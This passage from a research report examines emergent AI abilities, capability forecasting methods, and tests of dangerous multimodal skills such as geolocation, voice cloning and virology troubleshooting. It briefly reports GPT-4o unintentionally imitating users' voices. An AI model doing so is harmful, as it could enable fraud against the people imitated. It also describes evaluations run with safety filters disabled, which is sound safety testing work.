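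This also affects the BIG-Bench analysis, in which Schaeffer's group used the Brier score to show that apparent jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared. Du and colleagues argue that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks, so there was still a threshold. Their argument relies on a guess about how Schaeffer's group normalised the scores. The probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer has a similar problem. It can rise because the model gets better at writing plausible answers in general, including wrong ones, so researchers should compare it with the probabilities of the alternatives.

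In Du's study, scores start to improve at a threshold and then rise gradually. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some abilities are hard to predict by extrapolation than that they arrive all at once. The group also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All of them scored close to chance on the four benchmarks, so a line fitted to those scores would have predicted no progress.

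A threshold in loss can also explain why an ability appears at different sizes in different model families. In the invented scaling law from the start of the report, the loss is 1.8 plus a size term and a data term. Suppose an ability needs a loss of 2.2. With 64 billion training tokens, the data term is 0.30, so the size term must fall to 0.10, which takes 27 billion parameters. With 512 billion tokens, the data term is 0.15, so the size term only has to fall to 0.25, which takes 1.7 billion parameters. Researchers who compared models trained on 64 billion tokens might call the ability emergent at 27 billion parameters, although a much smaller model could have learned it from more data.

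The 2.2 value applies only to Du's models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training data. Du's group also tested continuous metrics on only two of the four benchmarks. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti's group cites an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on downstream tasks after the data changed.

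Berti and colleagues also describe experiments by Gu's group, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both changes appeared in the loss on held-out data, which is a continuous measure.

Other claims of this kind are weaker. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Its loss curve looked smooth, but the number of correct words changed abruptly. A word is correct only if every character is right, so the p^L argument could explain the change. The several statistical measures they used were also based on the words the model wrote.

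*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and internal representations. They do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a new mechanism inside the model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability is emergent. Researchers should use a continuous score where possible, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove worked examples from them. They should also look for a change inside the model that comes before the visible jump.

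### When repeated runs split into two groups

Developers usually train a large model only once, so they don't know whether a second run would gain the same abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data.

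The researchers trained models on two tasks, counting and addition. In the counting task, a model received two numbers and had to list every number from the first to the second. Its training examples had up to 30 numbers, and the test had 60. In the addition task, the training examples had up to 35 digits and the test had 40. The researchers made addition easier by letting the model write the answer backwards and by adding markers that showed which digits belonged together. At each model size, they trained 250 models to count and 200 to add.

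At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer examples well and one that failed on most of them. An average is misleading here. If 30 of 100 runs score 90% and the other 70 score zero, the average is 27%, which no run scored. A single run is also misleading, because it will suggest either that all models of this size have the ability or that none do.

With one run at each size, the score jumps whenever a run from the lower group is followed by one from the upper group. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sharp jump or an almost straight line from the same kind of model and the same data by changing the seed. Across all the runs, the most common score rose suddenly with size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually.

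In the addition task, the upper group of runs appeared suddenly, once models had three layers or were two attention heads wide. No run succeeded below that size, and successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes. A jump in a large model may therefore occur well above the smallest size at which a model could have learned the ability with a luckier random seed.

The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, so exact match alone didn't cause the split. The counting task also showed inverse scaling: average accuracy fell for a while as the models became wider, because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving. A released model usually comes from one long training run, so some cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one could have a similar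 cause.

Training large models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the researchers simulated separate training runs. They took the trained language models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomly reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, which turns the model's final vectors into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They usually repeated this with 80 different seeds for each mixture.

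When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher, which the 1.5-billion-parameter models did consistently at 10%. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss and was very unlikely to be chance in a statistical test (p-value below 0.001). The loss on the training data, however, formed a single smooth group and would not have shown a developer which models had learned the task.

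Random guessing would score 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer with a valid option. Only the models above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a sudden change in following a format than of a sudden change in knowledge.

The simulated runs also differ from real ones. All the copies began with mostly the same trained weights, which could make them more alike than independent models, but the damage to the last layers could have created a split that ordinary training would not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) avoids these problems by using ten complete training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some abilities again appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned the attention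 patterns a task needs. These models are far smaller than current products, and in Zhao's experiments larger models usually succeeded more reliably. Random variation may therefore matter most for abilities that a large model has only just become able to learn.

Berti and colleagues also cite evidence against sharp jumps from Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones and found no sudden transition on any benchmark. Average scores changed gradually with size, and sometimes fell. But the models came from many developers and used different data. If each family gained an ability suddenly at a different size, the average over all of them would still rise smoothly. The analysis is good evidence that models in general don't gain these abilities at a single size, but it provides little evidence about any one family.

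### When the harm itself is all or nothing

In some dangerous tasks, partial success is useless. If a person needs 20 steps to work and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, exact match is the metric that corresponds to the harm. Gradual improvement in a model's accuracy on individual steps can then cause a large change in what the person can achieve.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes 40% fewer mistakes per step than the last.

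| Model | Mistakes per step | p | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| Second | 12% | 0.88 | 7.8% |
| Third | 7.2% | 0.928 | 22% |
| Fourth | 4.3% | 0.957 | 41% |

A tester who had measured p for the first three models could have predicted the fourth model's performance fairly well. Measuring p also reveals small improvements with less testing. In 50 attempts at the whole task, the first model would have about a 56% chance of failing every time, and the tester might conclude that it had no relevant ability. Fifty attempts at each of the 20 steps would give 1,000 results and an estimate of p with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

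The Schaeffer study doesn't support the broad claim that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a section heading in an article about the study published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The study mostly found smooth measures for abilities that researchers already knew about. To predict a new dangerous ability, testers would have to know which steps to measure before it appeared, and progress on those steps would have to be smooth.

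An average over the steps can also hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 19 steps that need only text, but only 1% of the time on the last, which requires reading an instrument in a photograph. The average is 94%, so p^L would predict success on the whole task in about 30% of attempts, but the actual rate would be 0.8%. If a later model succeeds on the difficult step 90% of the time, the average rises only to 98.6%, while success on the whole task rises to 74%. Testers would get a warning only if they measured that step separately and it improved gradually.

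Measuring p would not have helped with an ability like those in Du's study before the loss reached the threshold, because p, the probability of a correct answer, was still flat. If repeated runs split into two groups, tests on smaller models might at best give the chance that a larger run will succeed, but they couldn't show which group it would fall into. Testing checkpoints during the large run could show this, if testers checked often enough and had a suitable test.

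The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer's group acknowledges is false for real models. If a model with a p of 0.80 gets every step right in 80% of attempts and every step wrong in the rest, it completes the whole task 80% of the time, not the 1.2% the formula predicts. Mistakes often cluster in less extreme ways, for example when a model misunderstands the goal at the start. Testers therefore need to run the complete task sometimes, as well as testing the steps.

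The chance of success also depends on the user. If the user can recognise each failed step and retry it once, a p of 0.80 becomes an effective 0.96, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1.2% to 44%. A user who can already do 17 of the steps without help needs the model for only three, and has a 51% chance of success even without retries. The same model could therefore be almost useless to a beginner but a serious help to an expert, and the danger could rise sharply without any change in the model when better tools make mistakes easier to notice.

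## Can a capability be forecast before a model is trained?

Developers can forecast a large model's average loss well. They have also forecast scores on tasks that smaller models sometimes get right, but have had much less success predicting when a model will first gain an ability. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that this contrast is a risk. Predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, because they can estimate how much extra compute will improve them, but they can't foresee everything those models will do.

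Researchers at Anthropic compared forecasting a model's capabilities to forecasting the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. As models grow, performance on a single task can change quickly while the average loss falls smoothly. In DeepMind's Gopher family, for example, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The model with 280 billion parameters scored 60%.

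A forecaster also has to know which task to forecast. People can type anything into a language model, so some abilities stay unknown until someone asks for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. All the methods below start from a task or behaviour already named.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known successful forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed a training method that behaved predictably at different scales. OpenAI trained smaller models the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law to their loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast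 was very close.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using smaller models trained with up to 1/1,000 as much compute. It took the negative logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these values, and extrapolated the average, which fell as a power of compute.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the average is 4 for a model with 1/1,000 of the final compute and halves with every tenfold increase, to 2, 1 and then 0.5. If all the problems were equally hard, the pass rates would be 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The pass rate seems to rise suddenly, but the average logarithm halves at each step, and a forecaster can extend that pattern.

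The method requires small models to solve each problem at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. This is good evidence that developers can forecast improvement far ahead, at least when smaller models already have some of the ability.

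On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a forecaster who extrapolated from smaller models would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do even worse than those models did. The model reads about a bet and must say whether taking it was the right decision. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 is a bad one, even if the player happens to win. The prompt includes solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10^22 FLOPs of training compute. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline.

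### From compute to loss to accuracy

Scores on individual tasks often have a noisy relationship to model size or compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) explains that many researchers therefore forecast in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss from its planned size and data. They then plot smaller models' scores against their losses, fit a curve and read off the score at the predicted loss. This method assumes that models with equal loss have about equal ability, which was roughly true of the models Du and colleagues trained.

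Predicting the loss accurately can require testing many training settings on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

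Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A large model can therefore seem to perform better than forecast because the developer tuned the small ones badly. Lourie and colleagues warn that even after thorough tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate loss.

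Converting loss into a score can then magnify an error. Take an invented test with four options per question, on which accuracy follows the curve

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(20(L - 1.80)))

L is the loss. Accuracy starts at the guessing rate of 25%, rises towards 100% as the loss falls, and is halfway between them at a loss of 1.80. The table compares this curve with an otherwise identical one whose halfway point is 1.70.

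| Loss | Accuracy if the halfway point is 1.80 | Accuracy if the halfway point is 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 2.00 | 26.3% | 25.2% |
| 1.90 | 34% | 26.3% |
| 1.80 | 63% | 34% |
| 1.70 | 91% | 63% |

Suppose the first curve is correct and a developer forecasts a loss of 1.80, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%. If the actual loss is 1.90, the accuracy will be 34%, and if it is 1.70, the accuracy will be 91%. Either error is under 6% of the forecast loss. The best loss forecasts are much more accurate than that. Shukor's group predicted the loss of its 8-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.55%, and an error of that size would change the accuracy here by less than 4 points.

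It may be harder to find out where the curve rises. If the developer's small models all have losses of 2.00 or more, their scores will be within about 1 point of chance on either curve. A test would need more than 5,000 questions to distinguish the curves reliably at a loss of 2.00. Yet even if the developer could perfectly forecast that a larger model would have a loss of 1.80, the two curves would give forecasts of 63% and 34% for its score.

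### How often scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 text tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to find out how often loss and score have a simple relationship. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising steeply.

The 39% counts only tasks whose scores form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. It excludes steep S-shaped rises, though another formula might describe them. Gadre's group had also claimed only that averages over many tasks are predictable. But a safety tester usually cares about one particular ability, and an average can't show when that ability will appear.

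The trend can also change with the experiment. Gadre's group and a group led by Magnusson both tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Scores didn't rise steadily as loss fell in Gadre's results, but they followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's. The experiments differed in details such as the architecture and the number of answer options. Magnusson's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

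Researchers can reach different conclusions depending on which text they use to measure the loss. In one comparison of models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, the RedPajama models seemed to improve faster on a question-answering task called CoQA when the loss was measured on C4. When the loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve faster, even though the models and their answers were the same.

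Multiple-choice scores also depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer among four. The model answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, but not if a single wrong option gets more than 0.4.

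The group measured how strongly results on each question correlated with training compute in five families of text models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the group divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40%. The correlations were weaker still when each answer was scored as right or wrong, and using the Brier score did not return them to their original strength.

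Larger models often assign more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong options on multiple-choice questions. At the same probability for the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude, and the resulting forecast errors don't reliably cancel out over a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they don't show that this works.

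### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

If all of today's models score at chance on a task, their scores contain almost no information about when a better model will succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get more information by training weak models on the task itself. Fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, which means earlier in training or at a smaller size, and more fine-tuning data brings the threshold earlier still. The method has four steps:

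1. Save checkpoints from a small model's pretraining and fine-tune each one on different amounts of data from the task.
2. For each amount of data, find the loss T at which scores begin to rise. The researchers describe the scores with a flat line that bends upward at T: score = B + A × max(T - L, 0), where B is the score before the bend and A is the slope after it.
3. Fit a formula to the way T changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D. The best fit was T = k(log D)^a + c, where k, a and c are constants.
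4. Extend this formula down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

The group tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open text models. It fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used those of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to check the forecasts. The four tasks were MMLU, the mathematical problems in GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

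The researchers then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. The table shows the training compute of the first model to pass the threshold, divided by that of the most advanced model used for the forecast.

| Task | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are real forecasts of abilities that the small model didn't show when prompted normally. But the lead is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4's HumanEval results, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. The margin of 0.1 nats is also large enough to account for the whole difference between the two curves in the invented example above, and so between 63% and 34%. The group compared several versions of its formula on the same four tasks, so the formula's errors could be larger on a new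 task.

Snell's group made one forecast that it couldn't check. It fine-tuned the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had scored 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% on APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. From this, the group estimated that the threshold lay 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest model. By its conversion, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The gap of 0.15 nats therefore corresponds to a more than fourfold increase in parameters.

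The method could be useful for known dangers, because a developer can fine-tune a small model on a dangerous task before training a large one. Some of the most informative fits used only a few hundred examples. But somebody has to write those examples, and fine-tuning may help less with long tasks that combine many skills. It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring forward a change inside the model, or only reveal an ability the model already had.

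### Fitting across public models

A single model family usually has only three to five sizes to fit a curve to. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead combines results from 77 public text models in 21 families. Compute alone was not enough to compare these models, because some families use it more efficiently than others.

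"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses benchmark scores to build a measure of ability that works across model families. The benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The paper applies principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

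Ruan's group used an S-shaped curve to predict scores on harder tasks from the three numbers. The group fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both of which Wei's group had called emergent. The predictions were accurate, and far better than predictions from compute alone. The group also published its formulas in May 2024, before testing them on newer models. By September it had tested them on 20 such models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and reported that the formulas still worked.

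These results suggest that some apparent jumps are steep curves measured at too few points. Because the researchers published the formulas first, they are unlikely to have adjusted them to fit the answers. However, some of the weaker models had to score slightly above chance for the researchers to find where the curve begins to rise. On two arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models were near perfect that the researchers had to remove some of them to make the test meaningful.

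The method also requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which don't exist before training. A developer would first have to forecast those scores from the compute and the record of earlier models in the same family, then use them to forecast performance on the harder task. Errors in the first forecast would carry over into the second, and a new training method could make the earlier models a poor guide to the new one. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a model that takes actions over many rounds, from weaker models' results. GPT-4 already existed, so they could use its actual benchmark scores. It was the only model held out to test the predictions on one of the two agent tests, and one of two held out on the other.

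### Watching a run and inspecting its data

A developer who can't forecast an ability before training may be able to notice it during the run. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained small networks, called probes, to do this quickly. A probe takes the internal vectors that a checkpoint produces while processing a question and predicts the probability that the checkpoint would answer correctly. Because the checkpoint doesn't have to write an answer, testing a 7-billion-parameter model takes three minutes instead of about an hour.

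The researchers measured the probes with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher value to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their best type of probe averaged 0.79 on six text benchmarks, while predictions from the loss averaged 0.58. Results ranged from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval, although the HumanEval test had only 64 problems. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks questions, so a probe with a high AUROC can still be wrong about the model's overall score.

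Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on early checkpoints also worked on later ones, which could let a developer run frequent checks between full tests. But training a probe requires examples of both the model's successes and its failures, so if the model has never solved a task, the probe may miss the first checkpoint that can solve it. The method is a faster way to follow known abilities, but they offer little evidence that it can anticipate new ones.

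Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict unwanted side effects of fine-tuning before it begins. They built on the finding that models can pick up preferences from data that seems unrelated to them. In one case, fine-tuning on examples that never mention pandas made a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. Neither searching the data for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge it revealed this risk.

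The researchers ran the candidate examples through the original model and averaged its internal vectors. To imitate the effect of training, they added this average to the model's internal vectors while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
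| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted an increase but not how extreme it would be. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the preference almost disappeared. A developer who relied on the method would have underestimated the largest change in the table.

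Even the good results may overstate how well the method could predict in advance. Wang and colleagues added the average at a range of strengths and reported the best result as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the eventual outcome, a developer could not have chosen that strength before fine-tuning. The experiments also concern changes to a finished model, which are easier to predict than what a new model will learn from trillions of tokens.

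### Forecasts for image tasks

All of these forecasts are for text or code. GPT-4 accepts images, but the forecasts in OpenAI's report were for its loss on code and its pass rate on programming problems. The multimodal forecasts by Shukor's and Khandelwal's groups, described at the start of the report, were only for loss. They are encouraging for the first of the two forecasting steps, but give no reason to expect scores on particular image tasks to be as predictable.

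Image tasks may be harder to forecast. In the models that Liew's group trained, the relationship between caption loss and benchmark scores changed direction between two model sizes. Developers of multimodal models can also change the image resolution, the vision encoder or the point at which images enter training, and a curve fitted to one combination may not hold for another. Zhao, Dang and colleagues have a formula that relates errors on image questions to model size and the number of image tokens, but they fitted it to models that already existed.

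Snell's method would be a natural one to try. A developer could fine-tune checkpoints of a small multimodal model to read laboratory instruments from photographs, then forecast the loss at which a larger model will manage without fine-tuning. The developer would then need to test the forecast on the larger model, ideally with the same encoder and resolution. Ruan's approach would depend heavily on the choice of standard benchmarks. Written descriptions can replace most of what the images contribute to MMMU-Pro and MathVista, so a measure of ability built from these tests might predict verbal reasoning well but be a poor predictor of whether a model can trace a line or count small objects.

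### Forecasts by people

Experts can also forecast scores by judgement, which lets them consider factors that no scaling law includes. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert forecast a score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark for 2026. A model then scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets, but that set may be easier than the others, so the comparison is loose. One missed forecast also can't show that experts usually underestimate progress.

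The experts also had a harder job than OpenAI did with GPT-4, because they had to guess how much compute a model would use and how it would be trained, which OpenAI already knew. They also had to guess which tools and how many attempts testers would allow. A code interpreter added 53 points to Claude Opus 4.8's BabyVision score, so an expert who had foreseen the model's visual ability but not the code interpreter would still have gotten the score wrong. Forecasts would be easier to judge if they named the tools, the number of attempts and the exact set of questions.

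## Which dangerous capabilities depend on images or sound, and how are they tested?

Accepting a new kind of input can make a model more dangerous even if its knowledge stays the same. A text-only model's training data may include a lot about the road markings, roof tiles and roadside plants of different countries. But to find out where a stranger took a photograph, a user would have to describe these details to the model, and most people wouldn't know which ones matter. A model that accepts images can pick out the relevant details directly from the photograph. Similarly, a laboratory beginner who can't tell healthy cells from dying ones can't describe what has gone wrong, but can give the model a picture of the cells.

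Image input should help beginners more than experts, because experts can already describe what they see in words. New kinds of output can also be dangerous, since a model that can speak may be able to imitate a particular person's voice.

### People and places

OpenAI encountered several of these problems when it gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images, and it described its tests in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). A system card is a document in which a developer reports a released model's tests and safeguards.

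To test whether GPT-4V could identify people, OpenAI used public photo collections of celebrities and members of Congress, and photos of employees to represent less well-known people. It then trained the model to refuse such requests. GPT-4V refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The drop was due to the refusals and doesn't show that the model had lost the ability. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as a choice among five answers, so a model that guessed would have scored about 20%.

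According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. Face-search systems such as Clearview AI and PimEyes could identify far more people. A model with access to one of these systems could identify people it does not recognise itself, so testing the model alone could underestimate the risk.

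Refusing also made the model less useful to blind people. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, was testing an app based on GPT-4V, and by September 2023 its 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. Many of them wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4V could work out where a photograph was taken. In most cases it could narrow the location only to a city, which OpenAI thought made it less likely that someone could find a person's exact location with the model alone. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some requests about people in pictures. These covered identity, sensitive traits such as race, and unfounded conclusions about character, but not location.

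On the VisReason benchmark, a more recent model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched people at working out where photographs were taken, but scored far below them overall. One likely reason is that this task depends heavily on knowledge of the world, which the model has plenty of, and less on the exact positions of lines and shapes.

That result doesn't show how often a model could find the street where someone lives. Current models can also use tools, which GPT-4V's city-level result didn't cover. A model that enlarges a photograph, reads the name of a small shop and searches for its address may get much closer than one that relies on memory. A more useful test would measure how far the model's answer is from the true location, with and without tools, on photographs that have never been online.

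### Voices

GPT-4o, released in 2024, processes text, images and sound in one network and can reply in speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice during testing, without anyone intending it to. In one example, described in The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, it shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice like the user's.

A network that learns to generate speech has to learn how a given voice would continue. The conversation GPT-4o continues includes the user's voice, which may explain why it imitated that voice. OpenAI uses the same ability to give ChatGPT its own voices, so it couldn't remove the ability without losing that feature. But anyone who could control the ability might use it for fraud, by making the model sound like the victim's relative or employer.

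OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices, which it had created with actors, and used those voices in the training examples. It also built a classifier that checks the sound as the model generates it and cuts off the reply if the voice doesn't match the preset. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. False alarms would probably make up a larger share in ordinary use, where imitation is rare.

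Many of OpenAI's other speech tests could not have caught this problem because they scored only the text of GPT-4o's reply, and a transcript doesn't show whether the model imitated someone's voice. OpenAI made these tests by converting written questions into speech. It warns that artificial speech may not represent real users, who speak with different intonation, have noise in the background and talk over one another.

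Voice can also reveal who is speaking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, which raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. It was still supposed to name the source of a famous quotation, and its success on such permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%.

OpenAI's tests of political persuasion suggest that adding speech doesn't always make a model more dangerous. In a study with over 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips changed opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the risk from voice as low and the risk from text as just inside its medium category. The voice and text studies used different methods, so they don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing. Newer models may also have more convincing voices.

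### Laboratory images

In 2023 OpenAI judged that image input did not meaningfully change what GPT-4V could do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it did not make these a main focus of its image tests. Outside experts who tested the model found that it could interpret complex figures from scientific papers, but it sometimes merged neighbouring labels, missed symbols or misread colours. It also misidentified drugs, including fentanyl, from drawings of their chemical structures.

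GPT-4o was somewhat better a year later. It could sometimes recognise contamination in a picture of growing bacteria, though it often made mistakes with multi-panel figures. By November 2026, the best models could reliably solve more than half of the VIALS-AA tasks on scientific images. A developer who still relied on the 2023 judgement would wrongly treat vision as a bottleneck for many laboratory images.

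### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure how well models give practical help with laboratory work. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The expert-reviewed questions cover knowledge that competent laboratory workers need but would struggle to find on the web.

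Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists a score of 22% for human experts. This is better than it sounds, because a question can have several correct options. If a point requires choosing all of them and nothing else, someone who judges each of five options correctly 75% of the time will score only 24%.

Models now score well above that baseline. The table also draws on SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes results from SecureBio.

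| Who answered | Version of the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | VCT | 22% | Meta |
| Code World Model | 101 questions without images | 23.8% | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 101 questions without images | 27.3% | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 101 questions without images | 40.7% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | VCT | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | VCT | about 54% | SecureBio |
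| GPT-6 Astra | VCT | 57.8% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge, including VCT. SecureBio ran the tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off to find out what the model could do. SecureBio's scientists also questioned a version trained without refusals. They found that it gave meaningful help even to experts, but people still had to make up for its limited judgement.

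We can infer little about progress from the small gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra did worse than Sol on SecureBio's test of very specialised biology, scoring 61.6% against Sol's 67.6%. Astra's scores in SecureBio's tests also leave out questions that it refused, and this kind of adjustment can change a score a lot. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's set of 156 laboratory questions, Astra scored 48.4% before adjusting for refusals and 63.5% after. If the adjustment simply removes refused questions, Astra refused about a quarter of the questions.

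It is also unclear how much these scores depend on vision. SecureBio's summary gives a single VCT score for GPT-5.6 Sol. If half the questions had images, a score of 54% could mean 54% on both kinds of question, or 34% on those with images and 74% on those without. A model with the second pair of scores would be much less useful to a beginner with a photograph of a failed experiment.

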